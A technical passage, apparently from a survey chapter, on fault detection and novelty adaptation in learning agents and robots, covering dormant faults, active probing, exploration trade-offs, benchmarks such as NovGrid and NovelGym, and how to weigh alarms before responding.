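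Telemetry and movement therefore complement each other, though neither TeAR nor HealthNet combines them in this way. The calculation needs a curve k(T) measured on the healthy motor, because TeAR's assumed curves do not describe any particular robot. A simpler method is to test the joint with the same movement and load whenever the motor is cool, such as after regular rest periods like those of the AutoEval arms. If effectiveness returns to its old value after the rest, the loss was due to heat. If it stays low, the engineer should look for wear or a faulty sensor.

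Heat can be a symptom of wear. A stiff gearbox forces the motor to work harder, which makes it hotter. If a motor used to reach 60°C after 40 minutes of a job and now reaches it after 20, under the same load and at the same room temperature, it probably needs maintenance even though it recovers fully after every rest.

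## Changes that the agent's own behaviour hides

All of these diagnoses need data from the part in question. If a robot never moves one of its joints, the joint's motor can fail without affecting any reading, reward or prediction error. The failure matters only when a new task requires that joint, and by then the robot may have no time to adapt.

### Dormant changes

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. If π₀ is the agent's current policy, a change is dormant under π₀ when

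P_healthy(data up to time T | π₀) = P_changed(data up to time T | π₀)

for every T from the change until the agent receives its next task. This holds whenever the policy never takes an action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

Because the data have the same distribution with and without the fault, so does every statistic computed from them, including average reward, residuals and correlations between readings. Any test on these data is therefore as likely to raise an alarm without the fault as with it.

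More data do not help the agent detect a dormant change. In the earlier examples, a shift of δ standard deviations added an average of δ²/2 per reading to the log odds of a change, so a long enough record would reveal even a tiny shift. Under a dormant change, δ is exactly zero, so further readings add nothing to the log odds. The agent can rely only on what it knew beforehand. If idle motors of this type fail at a rate of 1 per cent a month, the chance that the motor has failed after a year is 11 per cent, whatever the rest of the robot's data look like.

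A part in constant use can also have a dormant fault. For example, a motor that has lost the top half of its torque range works normally as long as the policy uses only the lower half. A temperature sensor that can no longer read above 80°C is still accurate while the policy keeps the machine cooler than that.

### Two actuators, one unused

Suppose two actuators push the same load, and the outcome of each step is

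y = u₁ + g·u₂ + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The policy uses only the first actuator, so u₂ = 0. The effectiveness g of the second actuator falls from 1 to 0.6, but g·u₂ stays at zero.

To find the fault, the agent has to probe the second actuator by sending it a command that the task does not require. A probe of size 0.1 should move the load by 0.1 but moves it by only 0.06. This shortfall of 0.04 is 0.8 standard deviations of the noise. Averaging n probes raises the signal to 0.8√n standard deviations, so reaching three standard deviations takes 15 probes, since (3/0.8)² ≈ 14.1.

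| Probe size | Shift | Shift in standard deviations | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 1 |

If the alarm threshold is also three standard deviations, 15 probes will miss the fault nearly half the time, because noise can push the average to either side of the threshold. Catching it nine times out of ten takes 29 probes of size 0.1. Detecting milder faults takes many more probes, and at g = 0.9 it takes 225 to get a three-standard-deviation signal.

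Doubling the size of the probe cuts the number needed to about a quarter. If the harm a probe does grows with the square of its size, as heating in a motor roughly does, the total harm is about the same for any size. If every probe also does a fixed amount of harm, such as pausing production, a few large probes do less harm in total.

But large probes are riskier. If an obstacle is 0.3 away, a probe of 0.4 drives the load into it when the actuator is healthy, though a weak actuator would move the load only 0.24. A large command may also break a part that is already cracked.

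The agent can reduce this risk by using both actuators at once. With u₁ = −0.4 and u₂ = 0.4, the load stays in place on average in a healthy system but moves by −0.16 with the weak actuator. The signal is as strong as before, and the load moves less. The probe cannot show which of the two actuators is weak, but ordinary operation already tests the first one.

### Choosing commands that separate the faults

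Control engineers call diagnosis active if it uses such test signals and passive if it doesn't (*Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems*, 2017). In *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025) give an example much like the one above, in which the second of two actuators has lost half its effect and the commands never use it. They measure diagnosability by the average squared distance between the predictions of the true model and those of the closest false one, relative to the prediction uncertainty. Without probes, diagnosability in this example is 0, so no amount of data from the same commands can identify the fault. Probes of size 0.1 raise it to 0.64.

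One method chooses the next command that best separates all the candidate faults. It predicts the outcome under each fault and maximizes the geometric mean of the distances between each pair of predictions. Distances of 16, 1 and 0 have an ordinary mean of 5.7 but a geometric mean of 0, because one pair is indistinguishable. The method prefers distances of 4, 4 and 4, which have a mean of 4 by either measure and would let the agent tell all the faults apart.

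Kong and colleagues simulated a Mars satellite that could lose torque on any of three axes. When an ordinary attitude controller issued the commands, the diagnosis was wrong in over 45 per cent of trials, even with long records. Commands chosen for diagnosis led to far fewer wrong diagnoses, though the improvement was smaller when the researchers halved the permitted torque. In the one trial they show in detail, the satellite followed nearly the same path under both methods, so the better diagnosis did not require much disturbance.

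In a simulation of two leaking water tanks, the true fault was missing from the list of candidates in 20 per cent of trials. The full method rejects any candidate whose prediction errors are implausible, and if it has rejected them all, it treats them as equally probable again. Its failure rate approached zero, but without these two steps the rate settled at 20 per cent, probably because the diagnosis was wrong whenever the true fault was not on the list.

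### Diagnose, recover, certify

Beyond diagnosis, Nguyen and Huynh's method prepares a robot for several possible tasks before the next one is announced. The robot has a library of short test movements, each aimed at one actuator, and can do only a limited amount of testing.

The agent first chooses the test with the largest expected reduction in future loss per unit of cost. A test expected to reduce the loss by 6 at a cost of 3 is better than one expected to reduce it by 8 at a cost of 5. The agent therefore tests an actuator more often if likely or important tasks depend on it.

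The agent then compares the response with the signature of a fault. The signature h is the predicted response at a reference fault, such as an effectiveness of 0.35, minus the predicted healthy response. The residual r is the observed response minus the same healthy prediction. The matched score is

S = (r · h) / ‖h‖

Suppose the fault's signature is h = (0, −3, −4), which has length 5. A residual of (0, −1.5, −2) has a score of 2.5. A residual of (0, 4, −3) is twice as long but has a score of 0, because it is orthogonal to h. The score therefore stays low for many disturbances that would trigger a test based on the residual's size.

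Next, the agent updates its belief about which actuator is faulty. It sorts the score into one of five bins and uses calibration runs to find how likely that bin is under each hypothesis. If the agent gave the fault a probability of 0.1 and the bin is six times as likely with the fault as without it, the probability rises to 0.4.

The agent also estimates severity only if the bin is more likely with the fault than without it. In the example, the residual is half the signature, so the loss of effectiveness is about half the reference loss of 0.65, which gives g ≈ 0.68. The severity estimate never affects the choice of diagnostic tests or the belief about location. Nguyen and Huynh prove that, as a result, even a badly wrong severity model cannot change which actuator the method identifies.

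After an alarm, the agent may carry out a few more tests to refine the estimate. It then multiplies each actuator's commands by

c = E[g] / E[g²]

which minimizes the expected squared error in the delivered effect. If g is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, c is 0.75/0.625 = 1.2. This is well below the factor of 2 that would fully correct the weak actuator, because a factor of 2 would make a healthy one push twice as hard as intended.

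Finally, the agent predicts the return of the corrected policy on each possible task, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes a lower bound:

L = μ − σ·√((1 − α)/α)

With α = 0.1, the bound is μ − 3σ, and the true return should fall below it at most 10 per cent of the time. If the task requires a return of 0.85, a prediction of 0.94 with σ = 0.02 passes because the bound is 0.88. With σ = 0.04, the bound is 0.82, so the agent abstains and uses a fallback policy for that task.

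### Results in simulation

Nguyen and Huynh's main experiments used six robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo. The current policy moved only one actuator. In 80 per cent of trials, one of the others dropped to an effectiveness of 0.35. Each future task was to reproduce the movement that a healthy robot makes when it pulses one particular actuator, and the best possible return was 1. The comparison included seven other ways of choosing tests, from random selection to methods that maximize information, all with the same library, budget and rules for correction and abstention. The table gives the best result among the seven in each column.

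| Robot | Unused actuators | Faults detected | Best other method | Return | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% | 0.987 | 0.969 |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.994 | 0.892 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% | 0.991 | 0.960 |

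The method had the highest return on four of the six robots, but return is a poor measure of detection. On Humanoid, the method missed five in six faults and still scored 0.992, because each fault affects only one of 16 equally likely tasks. About 95 per cent of the score comes from cases where the fault makes no difference.

Another comparison, on four of the robots, seems to count only the tasks that a fault affects. The method's return was 0.940, against 0.799 for the best alternative. With no further tests after the alarm, the returns were 0.906 and 0.770. One of the seven alternatives chooses its diagnostic tests by the same rule as the method, so most of the gain probably comes from the matched score and the severity estimate rather than the choice of tests.

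On three robots, raising the probe size from 0.10 to 0.25 reduced the average error in g from 0.26 to 0.19 and raised the return on affected tasks from 0.889 to 0.925. Raising the probe size to 0.35 increased the return only to 0.926.

### Where the method does not help

The advantage disappears for mild faults. In two other simulated tasks, a two-legged walker and a racing car, the method had the lowest loss at an effectiveness of 0.3, came second at 0.5 and tied for first at 0.7. Across eleven simplified models of machines such as aircraft, pumps and wind turbines, it led only when the fault was at least as severe as the reference fault, because the response to a milder fault is too hard to distinguish from noise.

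The method also did worse where the response was not proportional to the fault. A battery pack's response levels off and depends on its charge, so the method assigned high confidence to a wrong estimate of the fault's severity. In an inventory simulation where suppliers delivered only part of each order, it wrongly classed between 4 and 8 per cent of contracts as ready, compared with at most about 1 per cent for the best alternative. In a power-grid simulation, some corrections required generators to change their output faster than they physically could.

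Nguyen and Huynh calibrated the method at a fault severity of 0.35 and tested it at four other severities on MuJoCo robots. It had a higher return on affected tasks than any alternative. But its overall loss, which also counts healthy trials, was worse than the best alternative's at all four severities, so estimating the fault well did not make up for poor decisions about when to act on the estimate.

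The lower bounds were too optimistic. They should fail at most 10 per cent of the time, but failed in 15.4 per cent of cases on four MuJoCo robots and in 26.7 per cent on two versions of the walker. Requiring supporting evidence for severity estimates reduced failures on the walker only slightly, from 29.3 to 26.7 per cent, but raised abstentions from 15 to 64 per cent.

The method assumes that at most one actuator has changed, that its signature is known, and that the prediction models are well calibrated. Calibration takes labelled examples of faults, which are easy to produce in a simulator but may require damaging a real machine. Every test also started from a saved state, which a real robot can restore only approximately. Nguyen and Huynh did not test the method on hardware and describe its bounds as empirical rather than as safety guarantees.

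Probing also does not distinguish a weak motor from a sensor that reads too low, so the agent may still need a second measurement. If no available action exercises the changed part, no algorithm can detect the change, as Gerogiannis and colleagues point out.

### Exploration as an accidental probe

An agent that is still learning tries actions that don't look best, and some of these will use parts that otherwise sit idle. If it has four actions and picks one at random in 10 per cent of steps, it tries each inferior action in 2.5 per cent of steps. It therefore takes about 600 steps to try any one of them 15 times by chance.

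Most agents are designed to explore less as they learn, because random actions reduce reward. A purely greedy policy doesn't explore at all, and even methods that never stop exploring entirely do it less and less often. Suppose an agent has tried an inferior action 10·ln(t) times by step t, a pattern typical of efficient learners in a fixed environment. The next 15 tries take about 35,000 steps if counted from step 10,000, but about 3.5 million if counted from step 1,000,000.

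Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. They study regret (lost reward) in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and there are no states. For an inferior action that becomes the best one for an unknown period, they show that, under mild conditions,

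regret with the change ≥ C·T / (regret without the change)

where T is the number of steps and C depends on the rewards. A learner whose regret grows only like log T in a fixed environment must therefore lose at least on the order of T/log T in some changed one. No policy can keep both below the order of √T. For a million steps, leaving out the constants, log T is 14, T/log T is 72,000 and √T is 1,000. An agent that wants to limit its losses after a change has to give up far more reward while nothing changes.

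The theorem concerns missed opportunities. A fault in a spare actuator does no harm until a task needs the actuator, but it also stays hidden until then because the agent does not use the actuator.

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* compares how two versions of a learner called Dyna-Q handle a visible change and a hidden one. In one maze, a barrier blocked the usual path and a longer path opened. Both versions found the new path after about 800 steps, since the old one no longer worked. In another maze, a shortcut opened while the usual path stayed clear, and only the version called Dyna-Q+ found it.

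Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus of f·√n to the value of an action that the agent last tried n steps ago in that state. In a one-step problem, the agent waits about (d/f)² steps before retrying an action that seems worse than the best one by d. With f = 0.01 and d = 0.5, that is 2,500 steps. The retries gave Dyna-Q+ a slightly lower reward before the shortcut opened. The bonus also has no upper limit and eventually outweighs any penalty, so on a real machine a designer would have to exclude dangerous actions explicitly.

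Random exploration, like the random test episodes described earlier, rarely produces a long sequence of correct commands. This makes it a poor way to test a part that needs such a sequence before it can be used, such as a spare arm that has to unfold first. In a planned test, the agent can send the sequence directly.

### Scheduling tests

How often to test depends on the cost of a test, the failure rate, and the cost of finding out too late. Suppose a full test of a spare actuator costs 1 unit of reward, the actuator fails on average once in 1,000 days, a task needs it once in 50 days, and attempting that task with a failed actuator costs 1,000 units. With a test every D days, a fault stays hidden for D/2 days on average, so the expected cost per day is about

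1/D + D/100

The cost is lowest at D = 10, where it is 0.2 a day. Without tests, each failure would eventually ruin one task, at an average cost of 1 a day. Testing daily would cost slightly more than not testing at all. If each test cost four times as much, the best interval would double to 20 days.

If the agent knows when it will need the part, testing it once before each task that uses it costs only 0.02 a day. Pilots do this when they move the rudder and ailerons before take-off. The test has to leave enough time for a repair, or an agent that finds a fault can only decline the task.

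The same probe can be much safer and less disruptive at one time than at another. A robot arm can test its spare joints while it waits for parts, with no people nearby and nothing in its gripper. But the test covers only those conditions, and a motor that lifts an empty gripper may still fail under load. Engineers cannot test some parts, such as an airbag, by using them. They can check the airbag's electrical circuit, which reveals a broken wire but not a propellant that no longer ignites.

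## Recognising new components and new processes

Wear changes parameter values in an agent's model of its environment. A motor with an effectiveness of 0.6, for example, still obeys the same equation as a healthy one. A new component, however, can change the form of the model, as when a second robot arm needs commands that the policy cannot issue.

A new sensor adds an input but doesn't change the physics, so the old policy works as well as before, and an agent that ignores the sensor only misses a chance to improve. The old policy never uses the action that a new actuator adds, so the action's benefits stay hidden, just like a dormant fault. The actuator may still disturb the old parts, for example when a second arm adds weight to the base of the first.

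A new machine or process adds state to the environment. If the agent's sensors cover that state, the agent receives unfamiliar readings. Otherwise, it can notice only that familiar actions have different results, or that the results vary more than before.

### Announced and unannounced additions

When a technician connects a new part, the control software usually has to register it, so the agent can receive the part's name, range and installation date. Knowing the date makes it easier to test whether the part has changed the agent's readings. If a new machine shifts a reading by one standard deviation and there is a long record from before the installation, the average of the next 18 readings will reveal the shift about nine times in ten at a threshold of three standard errors. The chance of a false alarm is 1 in 741 per installation. The CUSUM detector described earlier, which had to monitor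 50 readings a second continuously, needed about 40 readings to detect the same shift with one false alarm in two years.

Other additions arrive without notice, such as a replacement part under the old name or a new machine in the next hall. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much being told about a change helps agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They took tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, identified an assumption behind each solution, and changed the environment to make that assumption false. For example, a solution that saves a file in a certain folder fails if the folder becomes read-only. They kept an altered task only if the original solution failed and GPT-5.5 could still find another.

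On one of three test sets, seven models solved an average of 84.1 per cent of the original tasks and 53.4 per cent of the altered ones. When the instructions described the change but not how to respond to it, the models regained an average of 71.7 per cent of the lost performance.

Strong and weak agents differed more in how they responded to a changed task than in whether they noticed the change. GPT-5.5 recognised it in 80.6 per cent of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0 per cent, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. Weaker agents more often repeated the approach that had just failed. GPT-5.5's figures may be somewhat inflated, because the model helped select the tasks and judged which stage each attempt had reached. The recognition rates come only from altered tasks, so they do not measure false alarms.

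### Extending a set of rules

A rule-based agent can accept a new input without losing what it has learned. In XCS, each rule's condition gets one more symbol, initially #, which matches any value. Every rule then applies in the same situations as before and makes the same predictions. The new input becomes useful only where a rule's errors correlate with it.

Suppose a plant gains a valve and a sensor that shows whether it is open. In one situation the reward is 1,000 when the valve is open and 200 when it is shut, and each happens half the time. A rule that ignores the valve predicts 600, which is 400 too low when the valve is open and 400 too high when it is shut. Splitting the rule into one for the open valve, which predicts 1,000, and one for the shut valve, which predicts 200, removes the error. If the new sensor showed only whether the corridor light was on, the errors would average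 zero whether the light was on or off. Splitting the rule would then gain nothing and would leave each new rule with half the data.

XCS finds such a split by chance. With a mutation rate of 4 per cent per symbol and two offspring per run, the genetic algorithm makes the new symbol specific about once in 13 runs. This takes about 320 steps if the situation occurs constantly and the algorithm runs every 25 steps, but about 13,000 steps if the situation occurs once in 1,000 steps.

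The agent can use a faster, direct test: average each rule's errors separately for the open and the shut valve, and split the rule if the averages differ by more than noise would explain. With a noise standard deviation of 100, a difference of 800 is obvious after a few readings, while a difference of 20 takes about 900 readings to reach three standard errors. At that threshold, about two in 800 rules will pass by chance, so some false splits are likely.

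A new action leaves the existing rules valid, since each rule applies to one action. XCS creates rules for the new action through covering, which Reichhuber and Tomforde criticise because it works at random and doesn't use the rest of the population. If a second arm is identical to the first, copying the first arm's rules and changing the action would give much better starting estimates.

If the valve has no sensor, the agent has no input on which to split the rule, but the errors may still form a pattern over time. Suppose the valve stays in its position from one step to the next with probability 0.9. After a reward of 1,000 the next reward averages 920, and after a reward of 200 it averages 280. An agent that uses the last reward as an input can reduce its mean error from 400 to 144. The pattern is evidence of a hidden state but does not show what that state is, because a loose connector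 that fails for several steps at a time could produce the same rewards.

### Extending a neural network

The first layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights with one column for each input, so a new sensor needs a new column. If the new column's weights all start at zero, adding it does not change the network's outputs.

Training can still move these weights, because the correction to a weight is proportional to the error multiplied by the input. Let v be 1 when the valve is open and −1 when it is shut, and let the prediction be 600 + w·v, with w = 0 at first. Each update is

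w ← w + η·e·v

where e is the error and η the learning rate. With the valve open, e·v is 400 × 1. With the valve shut, it is −400 × −1. Both products are 400, so w grows towards 400, and with η = 0.1 it comes within 1 per cent of that value after 44 updates. For an unrelated input such as the corridor light, the products cancel on average. The criterion is the same as for splitting a rule. The difference is that a network uses the same weights in many situations, so training on the valve can damage predictions elsewhere unless the designer freezes the old weights at first.

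A new action needs a new output, and setting that output's initial weights to zero can be a bad choice. In a network that predicts the value of each action, the new action would start with a value of 0. If the other actions have values of about 600, a greedy agent will never try the new one. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the other actions have values of about −20, the agent will prefer the untested action in every state.

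A policy network avoids this problem more easily. It gives each action a score z and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^z. Setting the new score to

z_new = ln(ε/(1 − ε)) + ln(Σ e^(z_i))

where the sum runs over the old actions, gives the new action a probability of exactly ε and leaves the proportions among the old ones unchanged. With ε = 0.05, the agent tries the new actuator about once in 20 steps. The designer still has to rule out states in which a trial would be dangerous.

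### SAIL-ON and its test worlds

Much of the research on unannounced additions grew out of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme was called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, or SAIL-ON (Charles River Analytics, *Open-World AI*). According to *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026), it formally separated the abilities to detect a novelty, characterise it and adapt to it. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues built an early agent around the same three steps in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (2021).

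*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes NovGrid, a test world in which an agent learns to reach a goal in a grid of rooms. The rules change at an episode the agent does not know in advance. Balloch calls the change a barrier if it makes the best solutions longer, for instance because a door now needs two keys. The change is a shortcut if it makes them shorter, and a delta if their length stays the same, as when a different key opens the door.

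NovGrid keeps the number of actions and the size of the observations fixed, so it does not test newly added sensors or actuators, although an action that used to do nothing can gain an effect. Its results show the same asymmetry as Sutton's mazes. Dreamer, an agent that learns a neural model of its world, adapted fully when harmless lava became deadly, but it never found the shorter path across the lava when deadly lava became harmless. In a separate comparison of eleven exploration methods, only some found this kind of shortcut.

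NovelGym, by Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), comes closer to adding components. The agent's sensor measures the distance to each type of object in eight directions, so every new type adds eight inputs. The software automatically extends the inputs and actions and transfers the old weights. The task is to craft a pogo stick in 13 steps, which include breaking blocks, collecting rubber and trading with another character.

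### Comparing events with a symbolic model

Several agents in this field keep an explicit model of readable rules, so they can look for the particular rule that has failed. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes WorldCloner, which learns rules that predict the next state and then stops learning. If events violate the same rule twice in a row, or repeatedly contradict the predictions from the same state, WorldCloner signals a novelty and resumes learning. It can then split the violated rule along one feature and add a rule for the new event.

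This alarm suits environments where an action always has the same effect. A gripper that normally drops one part in twenty would drop two in a row by chance about once every 420 grips, causing a false alarm. Requiring five drops in a row would reduce false alarms to one every 3.4 million grips, but if the drop rate then doubled, the alarm would take 111,000 grips on average to detect it. A cumulative sum works much better here because it also counts drops that are not consecutive.

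*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, an agent that repairs its model instead of relearning it. The model has a separate element for each process, such as the flight of a ball or its bounce off a wall. When observations, state changes or performance differ from the model's predictions, HYDRA searches for a change to one or more elements that would make the model adequate again. For example, if a ball falls 2.5 metres in its first second instead of 4.9, halving gravity in the model explains the difference, which no change to the bounce can do. Engineers can read and check the repair. The search works best if the designers included an element for whatever changed, and Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that the space of possible changes is infinite.

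*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent learn a missing skill when its model has no suitable element. The agent makes a plan and checks after each action whether the expected effects have occurred. If they have not, it starts a reinforcement learner whose goal is to reach any state from which the rest of the plan will work. The learner receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching such a state, loses 350 if it gets there in a way that makes the final goal impossible, and loses 1 for every other step. It can also favour the new actions and the failed one when it explores. The agent stores the resulting skill and uses it whenever that action fails again.

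In one test, agents could no longer break trees without first fetching an axe from elsewhere in the grid. The version of RAPid-Learn with the highest success rate needed about 2,350 steps to recover and then succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes. Two agents that retrained their whole policy needed about 98,000 and 557,000 steps. In a harder test with a new kind of rubber tree, RAPid-Learn recovered in about 28,500 steps. The other two agents never recovered, even though Goel and colleagues had given them spare inputs and actions for the new objects before training.

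These tests took place in a deterministic world, where a failed action always means something has changed, so they are weak evidence about false alarms on a real machine. The agent also received a list of the new objects and actions, so it did not have to discover that they existed.

### Recovery and missed opportunities in NovelGym

The NovelGym experiments compared an improved version of this hybrid approach with an agent that retrained its old network. The table shows averages over ten runs for the versions without a curiosity reward. In all four cases, both agents eventually succeeded in at least 92 per cent of episodes.

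| Change | Success just after, hybrid | Success just after, transfer | Steps to recover, hybrid | Steps to recover, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 31% | 0% | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| Trader needs more distance | 50% | 6% | 96,480 | 350,880 |
| Fence around the trees | 59% | 0% | 66,400 | 701,760 |
| Crafting table on fire | 0% | 0% | 252,000 | 127,200 |

In Goel and colleagues' results, the transfer agent recovered from the fire in half as many steps as the hybrid agents, although they write that the hybrid agents recovered faster from every change. Even the fastest recovery in the table would take 22 minutes at 50 steps a second, and far longer on a machine that has to reset after each failed attempt.

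In a fifth test, a chest appeared that held every ingredient for the pogo stick. The hybrid agents ignored it because no action in their plan failed. The transfer agents completed the task in about three fewer steps, if negative values of the paper's time measure mean savings, as its discussion implies. The chest makes most of the 13 steps unnecessary, so they seem to have made little use of it.

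Training in altered environments can improve recovery. Singh and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. When half the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, the model's success rate rose from 11.1 to 29.5 per cent on new altered tasks and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on ordinary tasks. Making the model label each action during training as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised its success rate on altered tasks further, to 37.9 per cent.

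### Lifelong self-adaptation

A separate learning layer above the ordinary controller can also look for novelty. *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) proposed a layer that records the controller's inputs, states and actions, groups them into tasks, and updates the controller's learning models when a new task appears. The first version handled changes in the input data. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2024) extended it to new classes of outcome.

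The system was tested on DeltaIoT, a simulated network of 16 battery-powered sensors. Four of the sensors can each divide their messages between two links in six ways, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 possible settings. The outcome of a setting is a point on a plane whose axes are packet loss (the share of messages lost) and energy use. Each class of outcomes is an elliptical region of this plane, which the system represents by a normal distribution. A human operator ranks the classes, and the controller looks for a setting whose outcome falls in the best available class.

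The second layer works as follows:

1. Every ten control cycles, or about 100 minutes, it collects the recent outcomes.
2. It counts those that lie more than three standard deviations from every known class.
3. If they make up at least 20 per cent, it fits between one and five new classes to them.
4. It shows the new classes to the operator, who can redraw their boundaries and then ranks all the classes, old and new.
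5. It gives the controller the extended set of classes and the new ranking.

If a class follows its normal distribution exactly, only about 1 per cent of its outcomes lie outside the three-standard-deviation ellipse. A threshold of 20 per cent therefore makes alarms by chance very unlikely, but it misses a new class that accounts for only a tenth of the outcomes.

After 250 cycles of the main test, interference made most outcomes fall outside the known classes. The table covers the next 100 cycles. Utility ranges from 0 to 1 and gives packet loss four times the weight of energy use.

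| Controller | Packet loss | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with all classes known in advance | 17.7% | 0.81 |
| Second layer, with operator | 18.0% | 0.80 |
| Second layer, without operator | 38.0% | 0.58 |

Average utility was 0.79 with the operator and 0.68 without it, across six orders in which the classes could appear and two sets of priorities. The benefit was clear in three of the six orders, while every method did well in the other three.

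The layer without an operator detected the new classes but gained nothing from them, because nobody had ranked them. Gheibi and Weyns conclude that the operator's feedback is essential. Their conclusion holds where people's preferences exist only as a ranking of known outcomes. In DeltaIoT, however, they scored the results with a utility formula, which a controller could have used to rank the new classes itself. Also, the operator was a program that applied fixed preferences, so the tests did not include a real person's delays and mistakes.

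### Three hard cases

Replacing a part with a better one can make an existing policy perform worse. Suppose the cart gets a motor that is 50% stronger, so that g = 1.5. Under the policy u = −x, the cart overshoots at every step and its summed squared error rises from 1 to 1.33, the same as with a motor at half strength. A check for unfamiliar parts finds nothing because no input or action is new, but the change shows up immediately in the prediction errors. A better sensor is harder to detect because it makes the prediction errors smaller, so the detector must also treat unusually small errors as evidence of change.

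A familiar component can take on a new role. In one NovGrid test, a yellow key opens the door until the rules change, after which only the blue key does. The agent has seen both keys and the door before, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses the change. The agent still knows how to reach and pick up a key, and only has to revise the rule that connects the key with the door. A test of transitions can locate that rule, but an agent that discards its whole policy after an alarm has to relearn how to reach the keys.

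A new process may not affect the agent's performance. If someone installs a flickering lamp near a robot vacuum cleaner, a detector that monitors the robot's camera images may raise alarms all day even though the robot cleans as well as before. A detector based on reward avoids these alarms, but it would also miss the chest in NovelGym. The agent can instead record the lamp as a new part of the environment without retraining, and use that record if a later task depends on light.

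### Defining novelty apart from the agent's model

Goel and colleagues define an aspect of the world as novel to an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. The same change can therefore disable one agent and leave another unaffected. For example, a mirrored room layout is novel to an agent that relies on a stored map, but may not be novel to one that steers by its distance sensor.

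A definition of novelty that refers only to the environment gives the same answer for every agent, so engineers can compare detection and false alarm rates across agents. But it needs a list of the variables and rules that count, or every new scratch on a wall would be a novelty. Whoever writes the list is using a model of the environment, though not necessarily the agent's.

A third approach measures the effect on performance. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* keeps each agent's strategy fixed and records how a change in a game's rules alters that agent's share of wins or cash. This method measures harm well, but it assigns a value near zero to an opportunity such as the chest, because an agent with a fixed strategy never opens it.

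The definition of novelty affects the scores. The NovelGym paper treats the chest as not novel for the hybrid agents and leaves their results for it blank. But the chest meets the paper's own definition of a novelty, since these agents had never encountered one and could not have derived its contents. If every listed change to the environment counts, the hybrid agents failed to detect one of the five.

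## Re-evaluating learned knowledge after an alarm

A fault usually makes only part of an agent's knowledge wrong. If one motor of a robot arm weakens, the agent's knowledge of the other joints, the layout of the room and the sources of reward is still correct. An alarm may be false, and even a real one does not always show which knowledge is out of date. The agent therefore has to re-check what it has learned without throwing away what is still correct.

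### Eight responses to an alarm

The possible responses range from taking another measurement to starting again from nothing.

| Response | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more evidence | Everything | Time, during which a real fault may do harm |
| Raise the learning and exploration rates | The rules or network, but not their exact values | Noisier estimates and more poor actions |
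| Re-test selected rules | Every rule that passes | Test actions, and missed faults if the selection is wrong |
| Correct one part of a model | The rest of the model | The work of finding the right part |
| Restore stored knowledge | Old and current knowledge, if the agent saves both | Memory, and tests to find the version that fits |
| Hand over to a fallback policy | The learned policy, which stays unused for now | Lower reward while the fallback policy runs |
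| Retrain | Whatever the new training does not overwrite | A lot of new data, and perhaps some old skills |
| Reset | Nothing | All earlier learning |

An agent does not have to follow these steps in order. Handing over to a fallback policy changes the machine's behaviour completely, but it is easy to reverse. If a fault could injure somebody, the agent should hand over first and gather evidence afterwards. A reset is hard to reverse unless the agent has saved a copy of its old policy, which usually takes only some disk space.

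### How many alarms are real

Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and an hourly test detects it with a probability of 95 per cent but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of healthy hours. In 1,000 hours, there will be about 0.95 true alarms and 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 0.09

An agent that reset itself at every alarm would discard valid knowledge about ten times for every true fault. Alarms would come every 91 hours on average, so if relearning took 100 hours, the next alarm would often interrupt it. DARLING also resets its learner after every alarm, so it needs a test with very few false alarms.

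A second test helps a great deal because each positive result multiplies the odds of a real fault by 0.95/0.01 = 95. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to 0.095 after one alarm, and reach 9 after two, a probability of 90 per cent. After three alarms the probability is 99.9 per cent. Each repeat adds to a total delay of an hour or two, or less if the agent can repeat the test at once.

This calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If a warm afternoon caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause a second. If half of all false alarms recur when the agent repeats the test, a second alarm raises the probability only from 9 to 15 per cent. Evidence of a different kind, such as a reading from another sensor, is then more informative than a repeat.

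The probability needed to justify a response depends on what the response costs. If it saves B when the fault is real and wastes C when the alarm is false, it is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

C / (B + C)

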